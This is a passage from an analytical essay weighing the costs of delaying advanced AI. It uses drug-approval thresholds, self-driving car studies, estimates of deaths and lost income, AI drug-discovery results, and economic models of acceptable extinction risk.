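½ × c₁ × chance of approving a useless drug + ½ × c₂ × chance of rejecting a working drug + harm during the trial

Here c₁ is the harm a useless drug's side effects do to each patient, and c₂ is the harm each patient suffers if a working drug never arrives. Both run from 0 for full health to 1 for death. The estimate of c₂ is a disease's deaths plus the years people live with it, weighted by how disabling it is, divided by the number of people who have it or die of it. This gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which patients often survive for many years. The same method applied to the side effects of medical treatment in general gives a c₁ of 0.07.

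The last term covers the harm to trial participants who take a useless and harmful drug, and the harm from delay. Each extra participant makes a trial longer, so everyone else waits longer for a working drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that a trial with 1,000 people in each group harms patients 4 percent as much as never getting the drug would.

The trial produces a score showing how far the treated patients did better than the others, measured against the random variation one would expect. A useless drug scores 0 on average. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 people in each group, and a working drug scores about 2.8 on average. If the two errors were equally costly, the best pass mark would be halfway between, at 1.4. When the costs differ, the formula becomes:

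best pass mark = d/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/d

In this formula, d is the average score of a working drug. Missing a drug for pancreatic cancer does about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, so the pass mark falls from the usual 1.96 to about 0.6.

With a trial of this size, the usual mark would reject about 19 percent of working drugs. Expected harm, not counting harm during the trial, would be equivalent to about 6.9 deaths per 100 patients. The lower mark would let through many more useless drugs but reject only 1.2 percent of working ones, and expected harm would fall to the equivalent of about 1.4 deaths per 100 patients.

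| Disease | American patients in 2010 | Severity (c₂) | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,000 | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Leukaemia | 140,000 | 0.21 | 6.4% |
| HIV/AIDS | 1.2 million | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The number of patients has little effect on the best threshold once a disease affects more than about 200,000 people. Both errors harm the same group, so doubling its size doubles the harm from each and leaves their ratio unchanged.

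The thresholds for the deadliest diseases are probably too lenient. The calculation treats rejecting a drug that works as doing harm equal to the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would have cured it. But the trials are designed to detect a small effect, one eighth of the normal variation between patients. If a drug removed only a tenth of the harm from pancreatic cancer, c₂ would be 0.07. That is the severity of one form of viral pneumonia on the paper's list, which affects a similarly small number of people and has a best threshold of 4.5 percent. The general conclusion still holds, because missing a cure for a fatal disease does more harm than missing one for a mild disease.

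American drug regulation still starts from the risk of approving a drug that doesn't work. The FDA has issued draft guidance on using Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence, to judge whether drugs are safe and effective. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a statistician's commentary, notes with some disappointment that the first approach the guidance proposes is to calibrate trials to the Type I error rate, the chance that a trial finds an ineffective drug effective.

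### Releasing cars before they are nearly perfect

About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Mark Rosekind, then the country's chief road safety regulator, asking how many more might die while regulators waited for perfect self-driving cars.

Kalra and Groves (2017), researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, built a simulation to answer him. In *The Enemy of Good* they compared three policies, which let companies sell self-driving cars once they are 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver. They ran each policy through 500 possible futures, which differed in such things as how fast the cars spread and improved, and added up the road deaths.

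Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that over 15 years, the 10 percent policy led to fewer deaths than the stricter policies in nearly every future, saving from thousands to hundreds of thousands of lives. Over 30 years, it led to fewer deaths in every future. In some futures, waiting caused more than half a million additional deaths.

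Self-driving cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers would prevent only about 350 of the 35,200 deaths if they drove a tenth of all miles. The large savings come later, because cars that reach the roads sooner also spread sooner and improve through experience. Waiting led to few extra deaths only in scenarios where the cars improved quickly without being widely used, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

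Proving that self-driving cars are safe could also take a very long time. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how reliable they are on deaths and injuries. Test fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive that far.

Real crash data now supplement the simulation. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes crash figures covering 271 million miles up to June 2026. Its cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95 percent fewer than the 58 or so Waymo estimates human drivers would have had on the same streets. Crashes with any injury were 82 percent lower. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 percent lower, compared with 92 percent in Waymo's earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, so the advantage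 has lasted while the fleet's mileage has grown almost fivefold.

These are the company's own figures, although it uses public crash reports so that others can check them. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, point out that public data on self-driving cars don't include miles driven, which outsiders would need to calculate crash rates. The human benchmark excludes freeways and is adjusted for where the cars drive and for crashes that people don't report. These limitations seem unlikely to account for a difference as large as 95 percent. But the figures provide little evidence about deaths alone, because American drivers have a little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles and would probably have had only about three in 271 million.

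The case for very early release rests partly on the assumption that self-driving cars need widespread use to improve, and the data weaken that assumption. One company made its cars about 90 percent safer, at least for serious crashes on city streets, while driving less than a hundredth of one percent of the miles Americans drive in a year. Improvement without widespread use is therefore more plausible than it seemed in 2017, at least for a company that tests for many years and expands one city at a time. If other companies can do the same, waiting for a 90 percent improvement would have caused fewer deaths than many of the simulated futures suggest.

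The same data strengthen the case against further delay now that such cars exist. In early 2026, when its cars were driving 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they were preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. A city that keeps them out gives up that protection and can roughly estimate how much.

### How far the comparison reaches for AI

A regulator can withdraw a bad drug after approving it, and a carmaker can take unsafe cars off the road. Companies can also withdraw many AI products, as Anthropic temporarily did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But if a company publishes the files that make up a model, it can't get the copies back. If people lost control of a superintelligent system, they could not withdraw it. A check before release would also miss harm that occurs during development.

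The arguments for releasing drugs and cars early depend on learning from mistakes. In Peltzman's model, doctors stop prescribing drugs that disappoint them, and in the RAND simulation, cars improve as they drive more. Ordinary AI failures can be corrected in much the same way. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice, users complain and the company can correct the model. Amodei's doubts about a pause in 2023 also rest on the need to learn from real systems. But nobody would be left to learn after human extinction, and after a permanent loss of control, people could not act on what they had learned.

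A bad drug also harms mainly the people who take it. In the calculation for pancreatic cancer, approving a bad drug and rejecting a good one harm the same patients, so a lenient test makes sense. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a dangerous AI system for the same reason, but the system would also endanger everyone else, including billions of people who are not ill. The size of the group then no longer cancels out of the calculation, and the best standard becomes much stricter than the patient's situation would suggest.

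Suppose, for illustration, that delaying an AI system for a year would lead to a million deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay would save more lives on average than it loses if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Showing with 95 percent confidence that something fails less often than once in 8,000 attempts takes about 24,000 attempts without a failure. Drug companies can recruit more patients and car companies can drive more miles, but nobody can repeat the arrival of superintelligence 24,000 times. Testers can measure how often a model disobeys instructions, but estimating the probability of extinction from that rate takes a great deal of judgement.

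The harm from waiting is uncertain too. Trials of a drug awaiting approval show roughly how many people it would help. Most of the cures people hope for from advanced AI don't exist yet, so any death toll from delaying them depends on forecasts of what AI will discover and when. People who apply the drug and car studies to AI can copy the method of counting both errors, but they have to supply nearly all the numbers themselves.

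Finally, the FDA decides on one drug at a time. Over hundreds of decisions, bad luck with some drugs tends to even out, and the agency could set a lenient standard for pancreatic cancer drugs and a strict one for prostate cancer drugs. A pause on all frontier AI would affect medicine, warfare, office work and everything else at once. Governments could separate some of these decisions, for example by allowing a narrow system that designs proteins while holding back general systems that act on their own. Drugs designed with AI still have to go through ordinary trials that measure their effects, and regulators can withdraw the ones that turn out badly.

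## How many deaths a year of AI delay would cost

People who oppose slowing AI often begin with the number of people who die. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that these deaths will continue if humanity forgoes superintelligence. Some writers on internet forums multiply 60 million deaths a year by the length of a pause, and so attribute 600 million deaths to a ten-year pause. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) gave no number in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* but went furthest in assigning blame, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

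*How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million, based on United Nations data. Statistics Times (2025) uses the same data and gets 172,975 a day, so Bostrom's figure is slightly low. Both numbers are projections, because the UN estimates used in Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) end in 2023. The UN expects the total to rise to about 123 million a year by 2100 as the world's population ages. These counts can't settle the moral question of whether someone who delays a cure harms the patients.

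Bostrom uses the figure of 170,000 deaths a day to describe a world without superintelligence, and doesn't claim that each day of delay causes that many deaths. But his model of when to launch superintelligence implies an even higher toll. Because the average person alive today has about 40 years left, he assumes everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. Among eight billion people, that means about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number, because old people face most of the actual risk. The simplification matters less over several decades, but it greatly exaggerates the loss from a delay of a year or two.

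### From all deaths to the deaths a delay causes

Many of the 63 million would die whether or not AI arrived on time, so a delay causes only the deaths that AI would have averted.

Let A(t) be the number of deaths AI would avert in year t without a delay, minus any it causes through accidents or misuse. If a delay moves all the benefits back by D years, AI averts only A(t − D) deaths in year t, so the loss that year is A(t) − A(t − D). The total loss over all years is the area between the original and delayed curves.

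There is a simpler way to get the same answer. After ten years, people who waited an extra year for AI medicine have had nine years of its benefits instead of ten. They have missed the benefits of the tenth year, which are the largest if the benefits grow over time. So:

deaths caused by a delay of D years, counted up to year T = deaths AI would have averted in the last D years before T

If A(t) eventually levels off, the total loss is D times the plateau.

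If AI started averting deaths in 2030, and the number averted each year rose evenly to 30 million by 2050 and stayed there, a one-year delay would lead to about 750,000 more deaths in its first year, about 14 million in total by 2040 and 30 million by 2051. A ten-year delay would lead to 75 million more deaths by 2040 and eventually 300 million. That is half the forum estimate of 600 million, which is based on the assumption that nobody dies once advanced AI arrives.

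The result for a one-year delay changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Deaths in the first ten years | Deaths eventually |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents all 63 million deaths a year at once | 63 million | 63 million |
| Averted deaths rise to 30 million a year over 20 years | 14 million | 30 million |
| Averted deaths rise to 6.3 million a year (10 percent of deaths) over 20 years | 3 million | 6.3 million |
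| Averted deaths rise to 30 million a year, but other researchers are only six months behind AI | 7 million | 15 million |

The last row shows that other research can reduce the loss, but only if it would produce the cures before the delayed AI does. If AI would find a cure in 2035 and human researchers would find it in 2045, a one-year delay still adds a full year of deaths, because the delayed AI cure arrives in 2036. A 15-year delay adds only ten years of deaths, because the human cure arrives first. In the example with a plateau of 30 million, a 15-year delay would lead to 300 million deaths instead of 450 million.

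D is the delay to medical benefits, which can be shorter than the pause. During a pause in training, existing models stay in use and drugs already in trials continue on schedule. If developers later make up half of the lost time, the loss is half as large.

AI can only save these lives if it doesn't cause a catastrophe first. With a 10 percent chance of extinction at launch, the expected loss from a one-year delay falls from 30 million lives to 27 million.

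### Which deaths AI could avert

Andreessen wrote that AI could fix "scores of common causes of death", and gave car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war as examples. These are a small share of deaths in an ordinary year. Heart disease and strokes cause about a third of all deaths, and cancer about a sixth. Most of the victims are old, and an 80-year-old who is cured of cancer may die of a stroke a few years later. To delay tens of millions of deaths a year by more than a few years, AI would have to slow or reverse ageing as well as cure particular diseases. Bostrom expects superintelligence to do this, and his estimate of the benefits depends on it.

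AI can already help with some of these causes of death. Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and a pause in training frontier models wouldn't take them off the road. A death from a car crash counts toward the toll of a pause only if preventing it would have required a model that the pause blocked or delayed.

In poorer countries, many people die of conditions that doctors already know how to treat. Inter Press Service reports that 26 of every 1,000 babies worldwide now die in their first year, down from 138 in 1950. With 132 million births a year, that is about 3.4 million infant deaths. In the safest countries the rate is below 3 per 1,000, and if every country matched it, about 3 million more babies would survive each year. The shortages are mostly of clinics, staff, clean water and money. AI might help with these, for instance by giving good medical advice to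 nurses in places without doctors. But existing models can already do some of this, and if local health services have no medicines or staff, a better model will save few additional lives.

New treatments also reach people at very different times. Combination drugs made HIV treatable in rich countries in 1996, but most Africans with the virus waited more than a decade for them. Slow distribution makes A(t) rise more slowly, so more of the deaths from a delay come later. If some patients never get the treatment, the plateau is lower, and so is the total number of deaths from the delay.

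According to the same Inter Press Service report, global life expectancy at birth rose from 46 years in 1950 to 74 today. But a 65-year-old's remaining life expectancy rose only from 11 years to 18, so much of the improvement came from saving children and younger adults. Further medical progress would have to come increasingly from treating the old, where gains have been slower.

### How fast medicine could move

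In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that, once powerful AI exists, it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. If he is right, the deaths AI averts would rise much faster than in the 20-year example. Suppose they rose to 30 million a year in ten years. A one-year delay would lead to about 28 million more deaths within those ten years, twice as many as over the same period in the 20-year example, although the eventual total would still be 30 million.

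The main obstacle to such speed is the need to test new treatments on people. Phase I trials mostly test a drug's safety, Phase II trials whether it seems to work, and Phase III trials whether it works in a larger group. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, cites an estimate that the three phases take 10.8 years on average for cancer drugs and that less than 5 percent pass all three. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need trials and then time to spread around the world. In his main models, death rates nevertheless fall as soon as superintelligence succeeds, which assumes that it would overcome these obstacles almost at once.

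Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so companies need many patients to detect any effect. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works four times as well needs about a sixteenth as many. But even a very good drug takes a long time to test if it is meant to prevent a disease that develops over decades, such as Alzheimer's. Researchers could shorten such a trial only by finding an early measurement, for example in patients' blood, that reliably predicts the later benefit.

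Regulators can move quickly. BioCentury's *Six first-in-class approvals in August* (2026) reports that the FDA approved the cancer drug daraxonrasib 40 days after the company applied, under a special priority programme. The agency is also trying to get trial data sooner. According to Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026), two trials have begun to send results to the FDA in real time, and the agency proposed a wider pilot for the summer of 2026. These changes shorten the paperwork and the gaps between phases, but patients in a trial still need to take a drug for long enough to see whether it works.

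If a drug depends on the new model, a one-year pause delays its approval by a year, however long the trials take. Long trials postpone the deaths caused by the pause but don't reduce their number.

A shortage of trial capacity would reduce the number of deaths caused by delaying AI. If drug companies already have more promising drugs than they can test, discovering a drug a year later may not delay its trial, because the drug would have had to wait anyway. No one has measured how common this is. But because so few drugs pass all three phases, companies evidently spend most of their trial capacity on drugs that fail. A model that could predict which drugs would fail would free much of that capacity, so delaying such a model could lead to many deaths.

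### What AI has achieved in medicine so far

AI-designed drugs offer the best evidence for judging these hopes, because researchers have tested some of them in patients. *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, found that the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI as of October 2026. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 new drugs approved by 9 October, so a general lack of approvals does not explain why none of the AI drugs had full approval.

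The most advanced clear example is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 review, this took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* describes the next step, a trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could forcefully breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while the placebo group could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

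Insilico plans to give the drug or a placebo to 320 patients for a year, and treated the first of them in September 2026. The trial is too small and short to show whether patients live longer. Its lead investigator, quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), expects approval to take three to four years from the start of this phase "under favorable conditions", which would mean 2029 or 2030. AI therefore saved about three years at the start, and the remaining steps are taking about as long as for any other drug.

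*Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) describes six statistical models that estimate a person's age from proteins in the blood. All six gave lower ages for patients who took the drug, based on data from 42 patients over 12 weeks. If such models turned out to predict how long people live, researchers could test anti-ageing drugs in months instead of decades. But rentosertib treats a disease that becomes more common with age, and a drug could change the proteins without slowing ageing. The result is a reason to run longer trials, but it doesn't yet add anything to an estimate of lives saved.

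A second drug, zasocitinib, is closer to approval. Takeda, which owns it, tested it on nearly 3,000 patients and expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. IntuitionLabs traces the drug to work that began around 2016, used physics-based simulations and targeted a protein already known to matter, although newspapers have called it an AI-designed pill. It treats psoriasis, a skin disease that is rarely the direct cause of death, so approving it would hardly affect the death toll.

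Results across all AI-designed drugs are mixed. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, another 2026 review, cites an analysis in which these drugs passed Phase I 80 to 90 percent of the time, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 percent. They passed Phase II only about 40 percent of the time, roughly the historical average. Taking the midpoints, 34 of every 100 AI-designed drugs would pass both phases, compared with 21 of every 100 ordinary drugs. The review's explanation is that AI has become good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules but isn't yet better at predicting whether acting on a particular protein will help patients.

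Even the Phase I advantage is uncertain. The analysis covered only about 60 to 75 drugs, and critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* point out that AI companies mostly choose well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a 2025 review, concludes that AI-designed drugs move through trials at about the same rate as others, and that their main benefit may be faster work before the trials. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a June 2026 review, also reports that a Recursion Pharmaceuticals drug had little effect, that Exscientia dropped a cancer programme after seeing a competitor's data, and that BenevolentAI cut its staff after its lead drug failed.

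This record supports a modest estimate of A(t) for the next few years, because almost any drug that saves many lives by 2030 is already in trials. It is much less informative about the 2040s. The drugs in the analysis had entered trials by 2023, and their designers used much weaker AI than exists in 2026. Forecasts like Amodei's are about systems that could plan experiments and figure out how diseases work, which is where the early drugs showed no advantage. There's no evidence yet that AI can do this well enough to change death rates, but drugs designed before 2023 couldn't have provided that evidence.

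### Exempting medical AI from a pause

If a government could pause general AI and let medical AI continue, it might avoid much of the loss. In response to Andreessen's manifesto, a Fortune columnist (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Most pause proposals cover the most capable general models, which could act on their own across many fields. Bostrom himself accepts that medical breakthroughs could come from less advanced AI, from specialised uses of advanced AI short of full deployment, or from research without AI.

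The tools behind today's AI-designed drugs are mostly specialised. Insilico used one program to choose the protein and another to design the molecule. IntuitionLabs also describes Chai Discovery, which reported that 16 percent of the antibodies its model designed from scratch attached to their targets, and Isomorphic Labs, which builds on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. None of these systems needs to write software, persuade people or pursue goals in the outside world, so a rule that applied only to general models would not affect them.

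The exemption would be harder to write for the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, which would also cover the computing infrastructure behind advanced AI and research into better algorithms. Medical AI runs on the same kinds of chips and benefits from the same research, so regulators would need to inspect what each data centre was training. Companies would also have an incentive to describe a general model as a medical one. Regulators could limit the data a system trains on and the actions it can take, but these limits are harder to define for broader tasks. A medical system that reads all of medical research, plans experiments and operates a laboratory may also be capable enough to cause the dangers the pause is meant to prevent. Some exempt tools could help people design harmful viruses or toxins.

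How many lives an exemption saves depends on the share of future cures that specialised tools could deliver. Suppose that, of the 30 million deaths averted each year in the earlier example, specialised AI and existing general models avert 10 million and more advanced general systems avert the other 20 million. A one-year pause with an exemption would then lead to 20 million additional deaths instead of 30 million. If the pause also freed chips and researchers for medical work, some of the 10 million might be saved sooner.

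Nobody knows how much of AI's medical benefit would be saved by exempting specialised tools from a pause. These tools have produced nearly all the identifiable medical progress so far, and an exemption would protect it. But they have mostly sped up the design of molecules, and the largest hoped-for gains depend on more general systems that would understand human biology better than scientists do. People who expect Amodei's compressed century should therefore expect an exemption to save only a small part of the benefit, while people who doubt it should expect a pause with an exemption to cause few deaths.

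### Counting years of life

A patient saved by a treatment later dies of something else, so the loss from a delay also depends on how many years each patient would have gained. A baby who is saved and lives an average lifespan gains 74 years. A typical 65-year-old has about 18 years left, and one with a serious illness usually has fewer even after a cure. Saving the 3.4 million babies who die each year would add about 250 million years of life, as many as saving 14 million people aged 65.

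Counting deaths also leaves out illnesses that people live with. If zasocitinib raised the quality of life of a million people with psoriasis from 0.90 to 0.95, on a scale where 1 is full health, they would gain 50,000 quality-adjusted life years for each year of treatment. Postponing 5,000 deaths by ten healthy years each would produce the same gain. A delay to treatments for arthritis, depression or chronic pain could therefore do considerable harm even if it caused few deaths.

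The reduction in catastrophe risk that would justify a delay depends on whether we count lives or years of life. Counting lives, the one-year delay that eventually leads to 30 million deaths breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points, since 30 million is about 0.4 percent of eight billion. If each of the 30 million would have gained ten years, the delay loses 300 million years of life. Extinction would take about 40 years from each of eight billion people, or 320 billion years in total, so counting years of life, the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points.

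If AI could restore people's youth, Bostrom assumes they would then live for about 1,400 years on average. The 30 million people who died during a delay would each lose centuries of life, but so would everyone who died in a catastrophe. Because the loss per person would be roughly the same in both cases, the break-even point returns to about 0.4 percentage points. It rises to about 0.8 if such treatments would prevent nearly all of today's 63 million deaths a year.

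## What slower growth costs

Delaying AI postpones income gains as well as cures. Workers whom AI would have made more productive earn less than they would have, and everyone pays more for things that AI would have made cheaper. Because people spend some of their income on staying alive, these losses may also lead to more deaths.

### How much income a delay postpones

The method for counting lost lives also works for lost income. If AI's yearly gain eventually levels off, a one-year delay costs one year of the full gain. In 2025 the economist Daron Acemoglu published one of the lowest estimates, that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years. If AI raised output by the same percentage and no further, a $100 trillion world economy would be $660 billion a year larger. A one-year delay would then have a one-time cost of $660 billion, or about $80 per person.

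The loss is much larger if AI raises the growth rate itself. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume that the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year without a takeover by advanced AI and by 5 to 40 percent a year with one. If fast growth starts a year late, the economy grows at the slow rate for that year, which lowers income in every later year by the fraction 1 − e^(−(g − 0.0175)), where g is the growth rate with AI.

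| Growth with AI | Income lost in each later year after a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 40% | 32% |

These are losses compared with a much richer world. At 30 percent growth, income doubles about every 28 months, and a one-year delay means people reach any given income about 11 months later.

Estimates vary so widely because economists disagree about how much work AI will take over. Some work still requires people, and their number grows slowly, which limits economic growth. If AI could do everything, the economy could grow as fast as companies added computing power and robots, so Growiec and Prettner take the historical pace of Moore's law, 20 to 30 percent a year, as a guide. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) had assumed 10 percent, five times the American average over the previous 150 years, and considered even that generous to AI. Low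 estimates assume that people remain essential to most production. Productivity may also stagnate or fall at first while companies reorganise around AI, in which case a delay would forgo little growth in its first few years.

The loss from delaying AI also depends on how fast the economy would grow without it. Growiec and Prettner point out that ageing populations and harder research problems could push that growth below 1.75 percent. The loss would then be larger, because people would live in a slower-growing economy during the delay.

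Estimates of growth and danger have to describe the same kind of AI. Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive growth requires people to hand over major decisions to AI, since waiting for human approval would slow everything down, and that this handover also creates the risk of extinction. A comparison that counts 30 percent growth as a benefit forgone therefore can't assume the low risk of an ordinary software tool. Likewise, Acemoglu's small estimated gain can't be used to show that delaying superintelligence would forgo almost nothing.

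If income grows by 30 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent, each year's income has a higher present value than the year before, so the loss in dollars grows without limit as the analyst looks further ahead. But an extra $1,000 matters much less to a millionaire than to someone who can't pay the rent. So economists compare lost income with a risk to life using utility, a measure of how much good the income does the person who has it.

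### When more income stops being worth the risk

Jones imagines an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone, and asks how long people should run it. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and the chance that humanity has survived has fallen to e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly hazard of extinction. If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, then after ten years consumption per person is 2.7 times as high and the chance that humanity has survived is about 90 percent.

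The best T maximises expected utility:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by g. It also brings a chance δ of losing everything, so its cost is δ times the value of a year of life. Jones measures that value in years of consumption and calls it v(c). People should stop when the cost has risen to equal the gain:

v(c) = g/δ

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they multiply both sides equally.

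For the United States, he starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million, or $250,000 per year of life for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If the annual hazard δ is 1 percent, another year of AI brings an expected loss worth 6 percent of a year's consumption and a gain of 10 percent, so people should continue. If δ is 2 percent, the loss rises to 12 percent and exceeds the gain, so they should never start. The break-even hazard is about 1.7 percent a year.

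As people get richer, v rises, because each extra purchase matters less and staying alive to enjoy the rest matters more. How quickly it rises depends on risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, and v equals 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's level. For v to reach 10, consumption has to rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, and by then the chance of extinction has reached one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today.

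| Risk aversion | δ = 1%: years of AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction | δ = 2%: years of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

Jones says he made up both hazards to illustrate the method. The answer also depends on the growth rate. At 5 percent growth, it is best under the rule not to start even when δ is 1 percent. At 30 percent growth and a hazard of 2 percent, the optimal choice under log utility is 30 years of AI, with a 45 percent chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, it is less than three years, with a 5 percent chance.

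Under this rule, the acceptable hazard also differs between rich and poor people. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and would accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8 percent. If AI's gains reached everyone, poor people would therefore lose the most from a delay. But the people who decide whether to build advanced AI are mostly rich, and by this reasoning they should be more cautious than the world's poor would want.

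In this model all the growth and danger arrive at once, and people choose only how long to use the AI. They cannot wait for it to become safer. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be the best choice while the risk can still fall, and he studied spending on safety in a 2025 paper.

### Why even infinite income is worth little

In a second model, he assumes AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start, followed by faster growth forever. A planner compares this with ordinary growth of 2 percent by adding up the discounted utility of everyone alive at each date, including people born later. The planner should use the AI if the extinction risk is below a certain cutoff.

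With a risk aversion of 2, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today. A year is worth 6 units now, 6.5 if consumption doubles, 6.9 if it rises tenfold, and never more than 7, so even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that improvement, since consumption doubles in about 35 years at 2 percent a year. The planner would accept a 4.9 percent chance of extinction for growth of 10 percent, and only 7.1 percent for infinite income immediately.

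Log utility has no upper limit, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite income. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much economic research assumes risk aversion above 1.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite income, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
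| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The last two columns show the largest acceptable risk if AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At a risk aversion of 2, the cutoff rises from about 5 percent to 29 percent. Extra money loses value as people get richer, but an extra year of life is worth about as much as the year before it, so longer lives can compensate for a larger risk to life than higher income can.

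For people with a risk aversion of 2 or more, nearly all the benefit that could justify a large gamble on AI comes from medicine. Forecasts of very fast growth therefore add little to the case against delay unless AI is also expected to make lives much longer, and AI's medical results so far give no direct evidence that lifespans will double.

With infinite income and no medical gain, giving more weight to the future lowers the cutoff at a risk aversion of 2 from 7 percent to 3 percent, because extinction then counts as a larger loss. With the death rate halved, it raises the cutoff from 30 percent to 91 percent, partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler case, where the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50 percent risk of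 extinction.

All these cutoffs treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think the extinction risk is worse, and Jones notes that taking their view would lower the cutoffs.

### A far more cautious planner

Growiec and Prettner study a similar question and find much stricter limits on the extinction risk a planner would accept. They assume 30 percent growth with AI and a discount rate of 3 percent. With log utility, the planner would accept a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner would accept only 0.28 percent, and with 2, about 0.001 percent.

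Growiec and Prettner also consider disasters that come later. An AI could share human goals at first and then drift away from them, or the side effects of rapid growth could build up unnoticed. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the AI takeover. If the hazard rose steadily as people got richer, the planner would never accept the AI. They conclude that AI capable of taking over should be delayed until it is almost completely safe.

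The difference from Jones's results comes largely from the value of staying alive in each model. Jones adds a constant to utility so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, in line with what people pay to avoid small risks. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the minimum a person needs to survive. Their cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which is roughly the ratio if consumption is in dollars a year and the minimum is one dollar.

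This makes little difference with log utility, where a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption. But with a risk aversion of 1.5, it is worth about 430 years of consumption. At $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million per year of life, or nearly $700 million for a person with 40 years left, compared with the usual $10 million. With a risk aversion of 2, the value is about a hundred times higher still.

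Replacing these values with Jones's figure of six, while keeping Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates, raises the acceptable extinction risk to about 59 percent with log utility, 16 percent at a risk aversion of 1.5 and 8 percent at 2. An extinction risk of a few percent then no longer rules out AI, so the extremely low cutoffs are weak evidence about how safe AI has to be.

Their main calculations leave out medical gains. They accept that including these would favour AI, but argue that AI could also raise other dangers, for instance by helping people design pathogens. Their treatment of late disasters improves on assuming a single risk at the start, because a successful launch doesn't prove that an AI will stay safe.

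### The price of one year

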